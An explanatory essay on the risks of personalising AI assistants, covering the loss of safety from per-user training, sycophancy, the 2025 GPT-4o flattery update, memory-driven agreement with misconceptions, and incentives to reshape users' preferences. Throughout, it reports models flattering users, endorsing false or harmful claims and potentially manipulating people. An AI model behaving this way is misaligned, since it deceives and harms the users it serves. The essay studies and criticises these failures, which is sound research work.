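A system can learn a person's preferences accurately and still serve that person badly. A user's choices between emails don't teach a model how to reason or when to refuse a dangerous request, and training on them can damage both abilities. The user may also prefer a reply because it is flattering, and the system's replies may change the user's preferences.

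### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues use the term "personalisation tax" for the capability or safety a model loses when it is fitted to one person. To measure it, they took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. They then tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two replies. After training on users from P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the model predicted their choices much better, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

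This probably happens because further training changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. If all of Mia's comparisons concern tone, a change that helps the model predict her taste slightly better lowers the training loss even if it makes the model worse at spotting a dangerous instruction, because nothing in her data penalises that.

On TL;DR, whose five raters mostly agreed, there was almost no tax. The extra training also barely improved predictions of their choices, so the model probably had little to learn from them. But TL;DR also differs from the other two datasets in having real raters and only one kind of task. A useful control would train the same reward model on each dataset's pooled choices. If its scores fell just as far, the tax would come from narrow training in general, not from personalisation.

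Freezing the shared model and fitting only user weights should protect these abilities, but a large personal weight can still override them. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 for everyone and Mia's weight on warmth is 3. A reply that is one unit less accurate and one unit warmer than its rival scores 1 point higher. Guan and colleagues put universal values first and use personal preferences only to choose among replies that meet a shared standard. The check for that standard should come from a model never trained on Mia's data, or personalization could weaken the safeguard too.

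### Why approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is the usual term for flattery by a language model. An assistant should agree with users who are right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

A system can learn to flatter even from someone who doesn't particularly want flattery. Suppose Tom makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and each time chooses between a reply that agrees and one that disagrees. He always picks agreement when he is right and picks it half the time when he is wrong, so agreement wins 90 of the 100 comparisons. If the reward model has a feature for agreement but none for whether the claim is true, it will predict a 90% chance that Tom wants agreement even when he is wrong, and more comparisons from him won't correct this.

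A shared model can also learn to agree with users too readily, but a personalised one can learn which users reward agreement most. If Ana likes being corrected and Tom doesn't, the personalised model will learn to agree with Tom even when he is wrong, because he rewards it for agreeing.

People's general preference for agreement is weaker than this account might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets of human choices. In HH, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much people reward agreement therefore seems to depend on who is choosing and what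 the researchers ask them to judge.

A model can still learn sycophancy when an AI judge replaces the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 desirable values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that validate the user's views. After training on such rules, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values.

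The best-known failure came from GPT-4o, a model shared by many users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI also said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

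### Do profiles and memories increase flattery?

Later studies found that profiles and memories often make models agree more with users, by amounts that depend on the model and the stored text. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 US college students. They gave models each student's conversations, or a short profile based on them, before asking for personal advice. Profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement by 9% for Gemini and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so personal information doesn't explain all of the effect.

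Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user to get the model to agree when it shouldn't. Adding that user's profile just before the message increased such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding another user's profile made little difference. The average increase fell to 2.4 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the message. Because the messages were meant to provoke inappropriate agreement, these figures don't show how often profiles cause it in everyday use.

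Kelley and Riedl (2026) found in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that personalisation can also make a model challenge users more. They gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of users. A judge compared personalised advice with ordinary advice and found that the personalised reply accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The personalised advice was more comforting and less direct, but it questioned the user's assumptions more. In debates, the effect reversed, and personalised replies were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. On factual questions, personalisation had no systematic effect.

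The two university studies reached different results on disputes in which a user may be at fault. Jain and colleagues found that most models became less likely to blame the user, whereas Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame. Kelley and Riedl rewrote the disputes in neutral language, used invented people and tested mostly different models, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

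The effect can be much larger when the stored text contains a mistaken belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that adding a user memory that pointed to a wrong answer raised one model's sycophancy rate on factual questions from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems with leaving the earlier conversation in the prompt. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed a misconception. For questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, the table shows how often it switched to the answer the misconception supported.

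| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

People strongly agreed on the answers to the moral questions, so the model wasn't just respecting a difference of opinion. Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy mainly to the step that condenses a conversation into short notes, which keeps the user's claim and often drops the assistant's correction. With the memory system Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy.

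### Changing the person instead of the reply

A system can also earn more approval by changing what a person approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward this, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose an assistant writes two emails for Tom, a month apart. Each can be either personal, reflecting his history with his brother, or generic. At first, Tom gives personal emails 5 points and generic ones 3. If the first email is generic, he gets used to that style, and a month later he gives generic emails 9 points and still gives personal ones 5.

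| Plan | Tom's taste at the time | His original taste | His changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two personal emails | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Two stock emails | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

A system that maximises the approval Tom gives at the time will choose stock emails, because the gain in the second month outweighs the loss in the first. This leaves him worse off by his original taste but much better off by his changed taste, and he may sincerely say that he is better off.

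Planning only one email ahead would remove the incentive here, since 5 is more than 3. But Carroll and colleagues point out that short-term planning encourages clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait but gives the system more time to benefit from changing someone's taste. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward the system for influencing people in ways they come to like.

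Scoring every email by Tom's original taste creates a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If he and his brother grow closer and he comes to prefer short notes, the system will keep writing emails that suit his old taste.

They also propose a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if none of the person's possible preferences would rank the result below having no system. Suppose Tom would otherwise write both emails himself and give each 4 points under either taste, for a total of 8. Two personal emails would pass, with 10 points under both tastes, but two stock emails would fail because his original taste gives them only 6. In some cases, though, the system can pass only by doing nothing. A tutor or therapy chatbot is supposed to change people, and some of a person's possible preferences may oppose the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives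 and find that each either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

This argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any deployed assistant has learned to change its users' tastes. But Kelley and Riedl cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people surer that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. An assistant that always took Tom's side could therefore affect his relationship with his brother.

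### Narrower views and tailored persuasion

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see. If Tom likes two articles from one political side, a system may show him more from that side and collect ratings only on those. It then has no ratings to show whether he would have valued an article from the other side.

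Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate how closely political explanations reflected their own views, when a model wrote them with and without the participant's chat history in its prompt. When a model could infer someone's politics accurately, the history moved its explanations towards that person's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The study didn't test whether reading these explanations narrowed anyone's views.

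Shared models may reduce the range of opinion in another way. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. None of these studies tests whether personalised assistants will polarise society, a prediction that rests mostly on comparisons with social media.

Manipulation is a more targeted danger. An assistant with a record of Tom's fear of losing his brother again could use that fear to sell him a subscription. Gârbacea argues that a detailed profile would reveal which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each person, but offers no measurements.

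Experiments on personalized persuasion give mixed results. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in short debates when it had basic facts about the other person, such as age and political affiliation. Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were, on average, no more persuasive than its untailored ones. In both studies, the model knew only a few facts about each person, so neither tested the case that worries critics most, an assistant with months of private conversations.

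### Where to set the limits

Kirk and colleagues link the benefits of personalisation to risks. A more useful assistant may encourage dependence, and one that respects a person's values may reinforce that person's biases. They recommend tiers of rules based on risk, but leave open who should set the rules.

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which divides an assistant's behaviour into three groups according to whether it mainly affects the user or also affects others. Style, tone, length and technical level can adapt freely. Personalization on sensitive or value-laden subjects needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people stay the same for everyone.

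Critics who favour shared standards worry that nobody can inspect millions of different assistants or hold their developers to account. Gârbacea replies that personalised systems can share a common core, which auditors could test. But the studies of flattery show that a user's profile can change how a model handles a false claim even when its weights and rules stay the same. Auditors would therefore have to test the core with many profiles and memories attached.

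Other critics doubt that preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on. A good doctor, for example, considers what patients want but doesn't measure success by their approval. Such standards would give an assistant a reason to correct Tom even if he never comes to like being corrected. The disagreement would then be about what the standards should be, and a general-purpose assistant has many roles to set them for.

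### A question about death

Style is hard to separate from values and facts, as an example from Guan and colleagues shows. Two users ask what happens after death. The one who prefers science gets a reply about the end of brain activity, while the one who wants spiritual guidance gets a reply that offers Jesus's promise in John 14:2 as an assurance. Guan and colleagues present both replies as honest.

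The comforting tone is style, and the use of Christian teaching reflects the user's values. But whether there is life after death is also a question about the world, and the two users get different answers. Adding "Christians believe" would make the second reply accurate for any reader, but the user may find those words cold and choose replies without them. A system that treats this as a preference about tone will drop the words, and its replies will then assert the belief instead of describing it.

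One solution is to exempt religious claims from fact-checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give claims based on faith or values their own label, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests agreement about facts separately from agreement about values. But if the same user then asks whether prayer can replace an operation, a reply in the reassuring style they still prefer could leave out the risk of dying without surgery.

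A fixed list of qualities that may vary can't handle both questions. A fixed rule against misleading people could handle them, but the system would have to check every claim in every reply against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader works roughly this way, and it matched experts' judgements on 92.9% of 99 test cases. That is accurate enough to compare models, but an assistant that relied on it would still make many mistakes.

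### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that let users change an assistant's manner but not its honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update. Its 2025 text added that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. The document still sets boundaries that users' instructions can't override.

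Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, but lets Claude phrase painful facts kindly and choose what to emphasise. Claude may also explain a religious teaching on the religion's own terms when the context makes clear that it is doing so. These rules would probably allow a faith-based reply about death, but not one that hid the risk of refusing surgery.

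The constitution also covers dependence, which is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is a higher standard than immediate approval, but Carroll and colleagues' argument applies to it too. Tom might reflect carefully and endorse the stock emails because a month of them has already changed his taste.

Publishing rules for a model's behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o while its own rules discouraged flattery. When Bensal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral questions, it adopted the user's mistaken view 1.6% of the time when the prompt contained the earlier conversation, and 40.2% of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0.
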